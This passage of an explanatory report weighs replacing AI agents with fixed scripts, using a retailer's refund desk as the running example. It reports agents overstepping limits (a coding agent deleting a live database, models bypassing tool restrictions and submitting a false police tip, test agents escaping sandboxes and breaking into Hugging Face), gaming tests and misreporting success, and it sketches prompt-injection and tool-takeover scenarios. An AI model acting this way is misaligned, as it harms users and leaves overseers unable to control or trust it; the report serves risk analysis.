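An agent can also give false information about its own work. For example, it might report that it checked the return scan when it hadn't. The agencies write that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, and that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation. So a retailer that tests the agent on a few hundred old emails can't be sure it will treat new ones the same way. A bug can make a script's log wrong, but a script can't recognise a test unless someone programs it to.

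The last of these hazards is opacity. If a customer asks why the agent refused a claim, the agent can write a plausible explanation, but the clerk cannot reliably check whether it gives the real reason. With a script, the clerk can point to the rule that the claim failed. Opacity rarely causes the first wrong decision, but it makes the mistake harder to find and correct, so the agent may repeat it for longer.

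Replacement removes most of the hazards in this group but not all, because fixed programs have some of them too. People can game a script once they work out its rules, and a program that many people have patched over the years can become almost as hard to understand as a model.

### What comes from permissions, rules and data

According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the privileges that an organisation gives its agents "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". In one of its scenarios, an agent installs security updates and can write to any file on a company's devices. An insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the update and deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider is not one of the privileged staff.

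An update script that accepted no requests in plain language would have ignored the remark about the logs, so that scenario comes from learning. But the script could still overwrite every file on every device. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, inherits the agent's access to the finance systems, and approves payments that look legitimate in the records. Conventional software with that access has the same weakness.

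Narrower permissions therefore help whether the retailer uses an agent or a script. Suppose the payment system accepts only an order number and always refunds the recorded price to the original card. Neither program could then send the money to a stranger's account. The agent could still refund the wrong order, but a mistake would cost less and a fraudster would have less to gain.

A wrong rule does the same harm whether an agent or a fixed program follows it. If someone writes "30 days from the order date" when the policy means delivery, customers with slow deliveries lose their refunds. An agent might sometimes do better, because a customer's email could mention that the parcel took five weeks to arrive. The test doesn't count this advantage, because it covers only the hazards that replacement would remove, not those it would add.

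Bad data is a common cause of accidents in other fields. Dobbe cites Leveson's argument that accidents often happen when the controller's model of a process doesn't match the process. The refund script's model is very simple: an order, a date and a scan. If the scan is wrong, the model is wrong, and the script pays the refund anyway. The agent gets the same scan and might pay it too.

Dobbe also discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The Dutch data protection agency concluded that officials had used a risk classification system, and Dobbe writes that the algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. A hand-written points table would have made the discrimination easier to see, but with the same inputs and similar weights, it would have picked out many of the same families. The remedy was to change the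 inputs and give people a proper way to contest the result.

### Three incidents

The test can help explain the three incidents below, in which agents caused harm or came close to it. All three involved open-ended work, unlike the refund desk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and list repetitive, well-defined work among the things agents can automate. Such work is usually also the easiest to script. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive tasks that may carry less risk than an agent, including dropping processes of little value.

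#### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a project belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin. Lemkin wrote on X that he had told the agent not to change anything without his permission.

A script could not have done the whole job, because Lemkin was building an application through conversation. Ordinary deployment tools could have handled the part that touched the database by applying only changes that a person had written out and approved. Such a tool would not have generated a change of its own during a freeze. But many faulty scripts have deleted data, and one with the same access could have done so here.

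Tighter permissions would have prevented the loss more directly. If the agent could have reached only a test copy of the database, its command would have destroyed nothing of value. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced a separation between test and live databases. This separation is an engineering control, unlike Lemkin's instruction, which was an administrative control.

#### Unwanted actions on real websites

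Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting round limits in Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

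The best-known case involved the police in Philadelphia. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a police website and submitted a form saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

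Part of the cause was a gap in the rules. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions ruled out logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". A crude script that filled every form it found with sample text would also have sent the police something. But it would not have invented a witness, and its meaningless text would have been less likely to mislead anyone.

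A script probably could not have done this job, because thinking up a sensible task for an arbitrary web page requires a learned model. Anthropic could instead have given the model saved copies of pages, or a connection that let it read but not submit. Either would have stopped the tip, but would have made the setup somewhat less realistic. Anthropic later turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works.

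Fortune reports a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. If the task involved one known form, a script might well have been enough, because a program that fills in the fields but has no code to press the submit button will stop at the same point every time.

Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Fixed programs don't do this. When a website refuses a script's request, the script reports an error or tries again, depending on what its programmer wrote. Persistence is useful when an agent has to find a missing order, but hazardous when the obstacle is there for a reason.

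#### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models were looking for the test's solutions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models.

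OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to learning. Training had rewarded some attempts to cheat, and the agents rarely gave up. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks accounted for 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Most agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it.

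A fixed program would not have behaved like this, but it could not have replaced the agents, because OpenAI wanted to measure their hacking ability. OpenAI had to choose between dropping the test and containing it better. The test design also contributed, since it gave an agent no safe way out of a task that seemed impossible. This flaw resembles a wrong rule, and OpenAI could have corrected it without changing the model.

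The agents' permissions were already fairly tight. They had no direct internet access, and OpenAI had not enabled communication between them in many of the training runs where the behaviour began. The agents bypassed both restrictions through flaws in a shared internal service. OpenAI's security team opened an incident on 5 July, blocked a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, but agents had reached the internet again by 8 July.

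Cutting the agents off from the shared service would have closed that route, and OpenAI says it is building more isolated sandboxes. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

This complicates the test, because "the same permissions" means the access that someone granted. A script stays within that access unless an attacker or a bug takes it further, but a capable agent may find more access by itself. The injury studies gave no reason to prefer a script to an agent with a firm payment limit. The break-in does give one, because a script does not look for ways around the limit.

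The argument from this incident is weaker for a refund desk, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, their task was to find exploits, and the agents mainly responsible used very large amounts of reasoning. An agent answering emails about kettles has much less reason to probe the payment system. Anthropic's cases are somewhat closer to ordinary use, and they also include agents getting around a tool's limits. If the retailer keeps an agent, it should enforce the £50 limit inside the payment system, under an account the agent can't change, rather than relying on a check in the agent's own tools.

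## Deciding whether a fixed program can do the task

Replacing the refund agent with a script would remove most of the hazards that come from its language model, but only if a script can do the work. The retailer can judge this before it builds anything, by asking six questions in order:

1. Does anyone need the task done?
2. What is the task for, and could a form, a data feed between systems or a changed process serve the same purpose?
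3. Can someone list the inputs?
4. Can experts write the rule, and do they agree on its results?
5. How often does the rule change?
6. Can the program detect a case that its rules do not cover?

Need and purpose come before the technical questions because they can change the answers. For example, nobody can list everything a customer might write in an email, but a returns form has only a few fields. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes the target as the minimum autonomy that reliably achieves the outcome. It adds that most of the company deployments in its sample were already fixed workflows in which a model carried out some steps.

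### What the task is for

Chemical safety has a method for the question about purpose, called functional substitution. *Advancing Safer Alternatives Through Functional Substitution* (Tickner, Schifano and colleagues, 2015) defines it as using information about what a chemical does to find, evaluate and select safer alternatives. Chemists who have to avoid a substance tend to look for a similar one. For example, a manufacturer might replace the bisphenol A in thermal paper with bisphenol S. Bisphenol S does the same job because its structure is similar, but it may also mimic oestrogen about as strongly.

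Tickner and colleagues distinguish three levels of function. The chemical function is what the substance does, such as dissolving grease. The end use function is what a particular process needs, such as clean metal parts. Function as service is the broader result someone wants, and at this level it makes sense to ask whether anyone needs the function at all. For example, people may not need antibacterial hand soap, since ordinary soap and water may work as well in most situations.

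When regulators restricted some chlorinated solvents, many firms switched to other solvents with similar toxicity. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute instead asked how to get grease off metal parts, which gave it many more options. The same three levels apply to an AI agent.

| Level | Degreasing metal parts | Refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical function | Use another solvent | Use another language model |
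| End use function | Clean the parts with water or ultrasound | Collect the details on a form and let a script check them |
| Function as service | Cut the metal in a way that leaves no grease to remove | Let the warehouse scan trigger the refund, so that nobody has to ask |

Switching to another language model would probably achieve little, because the new model would still be vulnerable to prompt injection. A changed process also counts as a substitute. The Government of Canada's *Examining opportunities to support the transition to safer chemicals in Canada* defines chemical substitution to include achieving the same function through "technological or organizational measures". *Combined Application of the Essential-Use and Functional Substitution Concepts* (Roy, Cousins and colleagues, 2022) combines functional substitution with the question of whether a use is essential in the first place.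 At the refund desk, some people email only to ask whether a parcel has arrived, and a tracking page would make those emails unnecessary.

Paying on the scan alone looks like the best option in the table, but the retailer would lose the refund emails, which are also how it learns that a kettle gave someone an electric shock. Tickner and colleagues make a similar point about chemicals: one chemical can serve several functions, and each use needs its own replacement. Formaldehyde, for instance, is an adhesive in building products and a preservative in medical laboratories. A form can keep the safety function of the emails if it asks whether the product hurt anyone or seemed dangerous.

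The options also depend on who is asking. A company that makes food cans can only look for a different lining, while the food producer could choose different packaging. The head of the refund desk can probably add a form, but may have no authority over the warehouse or the payment system. Someone with authority over the whole process should therefore answer the question about purpose, though Tickner and colleagues acknowledge that a wider search makes the options harder to compare.

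A direct data feed is usually the simplest way to move information from one system to another. Many companies instead use robotic process automation (RPA), in which a scripted program operates other software through its screens, clicking and typing as a person would. RPA needs no changes to the underlying systems, but it can break when somebody redesigns a screen. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2025) describes RPA as suitable for repetitive, rule-based tasks but favors integration platforms for connecting systems that have programming interfaces. A retailer that wants to link a warehouse scanner to a payment system should therefore connect them directly if it can.

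### Inputs, rules and exceptions

The retailer decides on a form and a script. The form asks for the order number, the item, a reason from a short list, and whether the product seemed dangerous. The list of reasons ends with "something else", which sends the case to a clerk. Every field now has a known set of possible values, so a programmer can say in advance what the script will do with each. Customers who can't use the form can still write to a clerk.

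Much of the logic for a fixed program is easy to write. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models grade the work of agents, gives eight rules for an agent that handles refunds at an online retailer. An ordinary program could follow six: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for that item, confirm eligibility before paying, refund exactly the authorised amount, and escalate if the customer isn't eligible. The other two forbid the agent from inventing the values it passes to its tools and from asserting anything to the customer that it hasn't observed. They are hardly necessary for a script, because it copies values from known fields and sends prewritten replies.

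Eligibility is harder, because a clearly written policy can still leave cases open. Amazon accepts returns of items "in unused condition", for example, but people may disagree about whether a particular item is unused. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 return requests built around such ambiguities. Two people who marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the requests disagreed substantially. Four language models also differed in their decisions. Simulated customers with extraverted or neurotic personalities got more favourable results than agreeable ones. All 40 requests were ambiguous by design, so the study can't show how common such cases are in ordinary trade.

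Where experts disagree, a script would apply one debatable reading to every customer, while an agent might vary its reading between customers. The script is more consistent, but it would be better to settle the disagreement first. The retailer could replace "unused" with something a warehouse worker can see, such as an unbroken seal, or leave those cases to a clerk. Jason Bloomberg's guest column for SiliconANGLE, *Why AI agents might not be right for you* (2026), argues that ordinary software is best when a task has a right answer, as payroll does. Agents make more sense for tasks such as business forecasting, where there may be no single right answer. Most refunds are more like payroll than forecasting.

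Frequent changes to the rule count against a script. *MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) describes how a metro operator usually updates its ticket kiosks for a new fare or a closed station. Someone files a request, a developer writes a patch, testers check that nothing else has broken, and everyone waits for the next software release. A language model could instead follow a plain-language description that the operator edits. Some of the delay in updating a script is useful, since it gives people a chance to catch mistakes. A script should easily keep up with a refund policy that changes twice a year, especially if the 30-day limit is in a settings file. If the retailer ran a new promotion every week with its own return terms, the script might often be out of date.

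The script also has to detect cases outside its rules. The safest design pays only when every field has an expected value and passes everything else to a clerk, so an unforeseen case causes a delay rather than a wrong payment. This works only if the rules come from varied examples. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, had an AI agent write programs from records of another agent's successful runs. One task was to move a particular phone alarm and disable the rest. The program written from a single record treated details of that request as part of the procedure and handled only four of ten new cases correctly. The program written from three records handled all ten.

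### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of real cases that the program can handle without passing them on. The retailer can estimate it from past cases before anyone writes code.

A company that wants to know whether a script can handle its refund requests starts by writing out the rule in full. It then draws 400 requests at random from a whole year, so that the sample includes January, when people return gifts. An assistant fills in the new form for each request from the customer's email. Two experienced clerks, working separately, see only the form, the order record and the return scan, and mark each case as "pay", "refuse" or "not settled by the rule". If they could read the emails, they would use facts that the script won't have, and the estimate of how many cases the script can settle would be too high.

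Suppose the clerks' labels come out like this:

| Labels | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both clerks say "pay", or both say "refuse" | 340 | 85% |
| Both say the rule doesn't settle the case | 38 | 9.5% |
| Only one says the rule settles it | 16 | 4% |
| One says "pay" and the other "refuse" | 6 | 1.5% |

The estimated coverage is 85% (340 of 400 cases), and the other 60 cases are exceptions. These include the 22 cases on which the clerks differed, because a rule that two experienced people read differently isn't clear enough to program. The six outright contradictions are worth checking more closely because they probably result from bad wording. With a sample of this size, the estimate could be off by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction by chance.

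Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of cases on which the two clerks agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each clerk uses each label. In 384 of 400 cases, the clerks agree on whether the rule settles the case, so p₀ is 0.96. Each says "settled" about 88% of the time, so pₑ and κ are both about 0.80. Kappa can mislead when one label dominates. Hendriks and a second rater gave the same score to 76 of 100 kiosk answers, yet a weighted version of kappa was only 0.25, because both gave most answers full marks. The retailer should therefore also look at the counts.

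Agreement doesn't show that the rule is right, since both clerks would apply a rule that counted the 30 days from the wrong date. The retailer should compare the clerks' labels with what it decided in each case and investigate the differences. If it then rewrites the rule, it needs a fresh sample, because the new wording will have been written to fit the old cases. Customers may also fill in the form less carefully than the assistant did, which would lower coverage in practice.

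No single coverage threshold suits every task. A script that handles 85% of refunds may be well worth having if clerks can manage the rest, or if the retailer gives a model a limited role in those cases. But the percentage counts all cases equally, and the 60 exceptions could include the largest claims and every report of a dangerous product. An organisation that already runs an agent can also study its logs. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) replaces an agent's recurring decisions with ones a standard algorithm has computed from probabilities and costs, and reports that the logs can be used to predict where this is worthwhile.

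### Tests of fixed programs against agents

Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, compared the two kinds of automation on three practice tasks from a website for RPA developers. They set up each task once in the RPA program UiPath and once as a written prompt for Anthropic's computer-use agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and used screenshots to operate a desktop.

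| Task | Successful runs (RPA; agent) | Average time (RPA; agent) | Time to build (RPA; agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy spreadsheet data into a web form whose layout keeps changing | 10 of 10; 0 of 1 | 140 s; none | 40 min; none |
| Watch a share price and report when it drops below $70 | 10 of 10; 9 of 10 | 54 s; 110 s | 38 min; 10 min |
| Extract details from four invoices | 10 of 10; 6 of 10 | 20 s; 203 s | 240 min; 15 min |

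The differences in speed were statistically significant, but with so few runs the differences in reliability were not. The agent read screens reasonably well. On the web form it found the right fields even as they moved, but it failed because the application froze. On the invoices it sometimes opened a spreadsheet program for no reason, which usually ruined the run. Both problems may be rarer in newer agents.

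RPA's main disadvantage was its build time, although this finding comes from one developer, who spent about two hours of the invoice task learning the text-recognition software and fixing a mistake. Each agent run on the invoices cost about $0.28. If a developer costs $50 an hour, the extra 225 minutes cost about $190, which would take roughly 670 runs to recover in saved agent fees.

AI can now write the fixed program too, which changes this calculation. The AI-written programs of García-Carrasco and colleagues took three to five minutes each to produce. If C is the total cost of producing a program, a the cost of one agent run and r the cost of one program run, the program pays for itself after C / (a − r) runs. For the task of following certain artists on a music service, C was $0.110, a was $0.002247 and r was $0.000023, which gives 50 runs, compared with 41 and 31 for the other two tasks.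 These figures leave out the cost of having people review the code, which would still be necessary.

The programs solved all 30 new cases and the agent solved 29, which is too small a difference to matter. But the typical program run cost 98 times less and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. Only one of the three programs, which removed songs by release year, ran entirely as ordinary code. The other two used a small model to answer one or two multiple-choice questions per run, such as which genre the user meant. The new cases had new data but no new kinds of request, so the test doesn't show how the programs would handle an unfamiliar kind of request.

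*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a script with an agent on a real task, fetching breast-scan reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's website. Each did the job twice, a week apart. Over 456 decisions about whether to download a document, the script made 5 errors and the agent made 16. The script took 16 seconds per patient and cost 3 cents per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost 19 cents. The agent missed five reports in the first round that it found in the second, although the patients were the same.

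The script's five errors came from code that sometimes picked the wrong part of the page. Schulz and colleagues found the fault in the logs and fixed it, and it did not recur. They could not explain why the agent's results varied. However, the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and fairly old model. The website also kept the same layout throughout, so the test did not cover layout changes, which are the script's main weakness.

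Hendriks found the opposite ranking at the ticket kiosk. On the parts of the test that software can mark automatically, a simple script that called a route planner and a fare calculator in a fixed order scored 84.6 out of 100. Two versions of GPT-5.6 scored 90.0 and 90.6, and the best model scored 93.6. On the full test, the script did well on routes (93.5) and fares (91.7), but much worse on policy changes (73.3), accessibility (69.7) and timing (52.1). The cases were invented to cover many situations and don't reflect how often passengers ask each kind of question, so the script would do better in a real station if most passengers just want a ticket.

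In these tests, scripts matched or beat agents when the steps were known in advance and the screens stayed the same, and did worse when each case needed its own judgement. None of the tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes, but an agent that calls a large model at every step is likely to remain slower and more expensive than a script that calls none. The tests measured success, time and cost rather than harm, so they support the claim that a script can do such work but provide little evidence of how much safer it is.

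The investor Tomasz Tunguz first gave every task in his office automation to a language model, which proceeded confidently but not always accurately. Six months later, ordinary code ran 65% of the steps in his 14 workflows, he reports in *Is AI Doing Less & Less?* (2026). Four workflows, including email routing and updates to his list of deals, made no model calls. Five used a model only to extract or summarise text, three combined code and models more evenly, and an agent still ran the other two entirely. This is one person's experience, reported without error rates, and he expects that newer models may make some of the code unnecessary.

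### Where written rules run out

Some tasks fail the questions about inputs and rules no matter how much an organisation changes its process. The most familiar examples are tasks that involve open-ended language. The retailer can replace refund emails with a form because it needs only a few facts from each customer, but a company that translates contracts or a charity that answers letters from people in distress needs the whole text.

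Perception is difficult for a similar reason, since nobody can list every way a scratched kettle might look in a photograph. The RPA version of the invoice task depended on software that recognises text in images. Such software usually contains a learned component, so even that program was probably not entirely fixed. The text-recognition software had a much narrower job than the agent, though, because it could read text but not choose actions.

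Research and most programming are difficult to reduce to written rules because the hard part is producing something new. In inventory control, where the whole job is deciding how much to order, the method in *Bellman Language Models* needed no language model while running and beat every published method. But when an agent in the same paper was assigned to fix faults in SymPy, a software library for algebra, few of its steps were decisions anyone could have made in advance. Tunguz's two remaining agent workflows, which investigate errors and convert data, are also difficult to reduce to rules because both are mostly coding work.

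Giving up the agent is a real loss in these areas, because a person would usually have to do the work instead. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with people on the same computer-based tasks. Where both succeeded, the agents took 88% less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an open-source agent cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. The cost averages include tasks that the agents failed, so they exaggerate the saving. But agents have become much more capable since then, and they now save time on a wider range of work. A software company that replaced its coding agents with scripts would lose most of what it uses them for. It would do better to script the routine steps around the coding, such as running tests and releasing approved changes, and to restrict what the agents can reach while they do the rest.

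## Building the replacement, in full or in part

Once the retailer knows that written rules can settle most of its refunds, it has to decide how much of the agent to replace. The four designs below are ordered from the most complete replacement to the least. The first three use no model while the refund desk is working, and the fourth keeps a model but doesn't let it act.

| Design | What goes in | What happens | What comes out | Learned hazards in operation |
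|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A dropped step or a checked form | Nothing, or fields the customer fills in | The form rejects impossible answers | A complete request for a clerk | None |
| 2. A script | The form, the order record and the return scan | Written rules decide | A payment, a refusal or an exception | None |
| 3. An AI-written program, frozen before use | The same as for the script | Code that people have tested decides | The same as for the script | None, but the code may contain the AI's mistakes |
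| 4. A model for one narrow step | The customer's email | The model fills in the form, and code checks it and decides | The same as for the script | Wrong or manipulated fields, and variation between runs |

### A dropped step or a checked form

The most complete replacement leaves no decisions to software. A retailer with a tracking page, for example, doesn't need to automate replies about whether a parcel has arrived. For other requests, it can put a form on its website and have clerks settle each case.

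A form can check an answer while the customer is still there to correct it. It can list the customer's recent orders, so nobody has to type an order number, and block submission until the customer picks an item. The clerk gets a complete request instead of an unsigned email about a kettle that doesn't work. The retailer's server has to repeat the form's checks, because a fraudster can send it data without using the form.

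Learned components can easily end up back in this design. Kharrat and van Leuken, two product managers at the software company Salesforce, describe older customer-service chatbots as rigidly following a decision tree, but when customers type their answers freely, a predictive model interprets them. A retailer that wants no model at all should offer buttons instead of a text field. A comments box on the form is safe from prompt injection as long as only clerks read the comments, but not if someone later has an agent act on them.

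### A script with a route for exceptions

Clerks do all the deciding in the first design. A script can take over the routine cases and pass the rest to them:

```
when a signed-in customer submits the form:
    if the order is missing or belongs to someone else:   send to clerk
    if the customer ticked "seemed dangerous":            send to clerk, urgent
    if the reason is "something else":                    send to clerk
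    if the item is already refunded or in dispute:        send to clerk
    if the warehouse has not scanned the parcel:          wait; after 14 days, send to clerk
    days = scan date - delivery date
    if days > 40:                                         refuse and give the reason
    if days > 30:                                         send to clerk
    if the price is above the limit:                      send to clerk
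    pay the recorded price to the original card
```

If any of the first ten lines ends a case, the script stops, so it reaches the payment only after every check has passed. A missing date or a failed look-up should also send the case to a clerk. The line about disputes covers customers who ask both the retailer and the card company for the same money, at least if they went to the card company first.

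The script uses two time limits because the policy's deadline is for sending the item back, and the script has only the date the warehouse scanned it. A parcel scanned on day 33 may well have been sent on time, so a clerk reviews anything scanned from day 31 to day 40.

The payment system should enforce the limit of one refund per item, because the script's own check can fail. If a customer submits the form twice within a second, two copies of the script may both find that the item has no refund yet, and both pay. The script should also record which line decided each case and which version of the rules was in force, so that a clerk can explain a refusal.

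This design depends heavily on the form. Rules usually work badly on documents that anyone can lay out as they like. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested text-matching rules on 5,680 scanned invoices. The rules correctly extracted only 20.3% of key fields such as the invoice number and the total, while a language model got 80%.

### An AI-written program, frozen before use

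A programmer could write the refund script in a day or so. For longer procedures, an AI can write the program from a description of the task or from records of an agent doing it. People then test, review and freeze the program, so the organisation runs exactly that version until someone approves another.

Trooskens and colleagues had a model write functions of 20 to 50 lines. Their system inserted these into templates with tested code for routine jobs such as reading a database. Each program went through a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run in isolation and a comparison with known correct answers. On 400 requests that required choosing a function and filling in its inputs, the system completed 384 (96%). The other 16 programs ran without error but gave wrong values, and only the comparison with known answers caught them. A retailer that checks only whether its program runs would miss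 faults like these.

The finished programs gave the same output every time, while a model called on each request was 95% repeatable, even with its randomness setting at zero. The programs took 4.5 milliseconds instead of two seconds. Writing a program used 9,600 tokens (the units of text that models process) and each direct request to the model used 552, so the program saved tokens overall after about 9,600 / 552 ≈ 17 requests.

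*FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig et al., 2026) compared programs with agents on 120 office analytics tasks, running each three times. The programs were correct and made identical tool calls in every run. An agent was right all three times on 79% of the tasks, or 96% with written instructions based on an earlier success. When a single prompt combined ten requests, the agent with instructions matched the outcome of its first run only 10% of the time. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one would probably have done better. The programs still called a model 1.5 times per run on average, mainly to interpret a request or word a reply, so many of them fall between this design and the next.

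#### What records of an agent's work leave out

An agent's records can contain mistakes that happened not to change the answer. In one of the office tasks, the agent compared totals instead of percentage growth, and the grader accepted the answer because both methods gave the same result that time. The written instructions preserved the mistake, and accuracy on that task fell to 67%, compared with 87% for an agent with no instructions. The AI that wrote the program noticed the mistake because Sabouri and colleagues had asked it to make a plan before writing code.

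Records of an agent's runs also leave out anything the agent didn't have to do in them. In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) turned three recorded runs of requesting money through a payment app into a workflow that needed 11 calls to other software instead of 34. They then rebuilt the workflow from two runs at a time and tested it on the third, and it passed 15 of 21 checks. All six failures came from one case, in which the recipient appeared only in the phone's contacts. The agent hadn't looked there in either of the other runs, so the workflow stopped without requesting any money. El Yadouni and Li wrote part of the tested program by hand, so the score doesn't measure their method alone.

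For another task, their system produced no program because the records did not show whether the agent had added songs to a playlist or removed them, and a wrong guess could have damaged someone's music library. A retailer should want the same caution from whoever writes its refund program, human or AI. If the examples don't show how to handle a partly returned set of pans, the program should send that return to a clerk.

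An AI's own report that its program works is weak evidence. García-Carrasco and colleagues had an AI write programs for phone and music tasks. In an early trial, the AI recreated the artists it had seen in the records, ran its program against that copy and reported success. The program matched the copy because both came from the same source. Testers should use cases the AI has never seen and run them against a test version of the real system.

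The same AI can also write different programs from the same records. Three attempts at the task of following artists produced programs with 20, 15 and 19 steps, all of which passed every test. A review therefore covers only one version of a program, and the retailer has to repeat the review if it asks the AI for a new version.

#### Freezing in production

*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026), by a Microsoft engineer, describes a system that turns an agent's repeated solutions to network faults into fixed programs. A procedure first moves to a hybrid form, in which a model only interprets and classifies. By default, this takes at least 10 successful runs with no safety violations, and the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of them. To become fully fixed, the procedure needs another 50 successful runs and 99% consistency in the model's classifications. It must also pass a full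 set of tests without the model, and a person must review its logic.

Over eight months, the share of faults that fixed programs handled rose from zero to about 45%, and the agent's cost per incident fell by more than 70%. These figures come from Microsoft's own experience, with no comparison group, but they show that the approach can work outside a benchmark.

When a fixed program fails in the system Malik describes, the system automatically returns it to the hybrid form, so a model starts interpreting data again without anyone deciding that it should. The retailer should avoid this. Speed may justify it in a network with tens of thousands of incidents a month, but refund cases can wait for a clerk while a programmer repairs the script.

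### Defects in AI-written code

Estimates of how often AI-written code is faulty vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found that models introduced a known vulnerability in about 44% of its coding tasks, almost the same as in the company's first report. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the tasks. Models passed 83% of the tests for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input field, but only 15% of those for cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's code. Veracode sells security testing, and it designed the tasks to test for particular weaknesses, so the 44% figure does not measure how much of all AI-written code is unsafe.

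*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 coding tasks. Automated scanners found defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about one third. The tasks were chosen because they tend to produce faulty code, and the scanners also flag trivial matters, such as an input that the code never uses.

Real attacks are a better test. Across three runs in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), AI models wrote web applications, and the experimenters attacked them. When the prompt didn't mention security, 51 of the 73 working applications withstood every attack, compared with 58 of 67 when the prompt included specific security requirements. Adding such requirements to a request takes little effort, so the retailer should do it.

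The code already in a project can also affect how secure an AI's new code is. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked five coding agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to fill gaps in real C and C++ projects. The share of secure answers was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. The effect was much smaller, 3.4%, when agents wrote a new application next to insecure ones. An AI that writes the refund script inside the retailer's old payment code could copy that code's flaws, so writing the script in a separate project would be safer.

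These figures would matter less if people wrote equally faulty code, but studies comparing the two have had mixed results. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (*Who Finishes the Job?*, 2026) followed changes to popular open-source projects in 2025. Within 30 days, 3.68% of the agents' accepted changes needed a confirmed fix, against 2.34% of people's. But *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found fewer scanner alerts in AI-written code than in human code (10.04 against 13.56 per thousand lines), though the number of high-risk alerts was about the same. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found no link between agents' changes and a higher risk of bugs.

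A study inside one company suggests why simple counts can mislead. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they may just have been busier.

AI-written code in ordinary projects is probably about as reliable as human code, or somewhat worse, so the retailer should review it at least as carefully. The review is manageable because a refund script is far shorter than most of the software in these studies. Even short code can be hard to read, though. Trooskens and colleagues' AI-written programs had an average complexity score, which counts the independent paths through a program, of 23.8, compared with 8 for human code. If a reviewer can't follow an AI's program, the retailer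 should ask for a simpler one.

### From operation to development

When a model writes a fixed program instead of handling each case itself, people can look for its mistakes before the program runs. A refund agent can make a new mistake on any email, and someone has to catch it before the money leaves. An AI that writes a refund program can also make mistakes, but they have no effect until someone runs the program. Before then, reviewers can spend a week on it, repeat a failed test, and compare it line by line with the previous version. This should be easier than approving hundreds of payments a day, which people do badly.

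An agent might misjudge one claim in fifty, whereas a faulty line in the program that replaces it misjudges every claim that reaches that line until somebody notices. The retailer could limit the damage by running the program alongside the clerks for a few weeks, with its payments switched off, and checking each case where their decisions differ.

Development also carries risks. A coding agent that studies old refund emails may come across text written to manipulate a model, so it needs invented or cleaned examples instead. It can work without access to the live payment system. A second AI can help review the code, but a person still has to read it, because Sun and colleagues found that agents asked to look for bugs recognised the vulnerability they had just introduced in only 69.9% of cases.

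#### Machine-checked proofs

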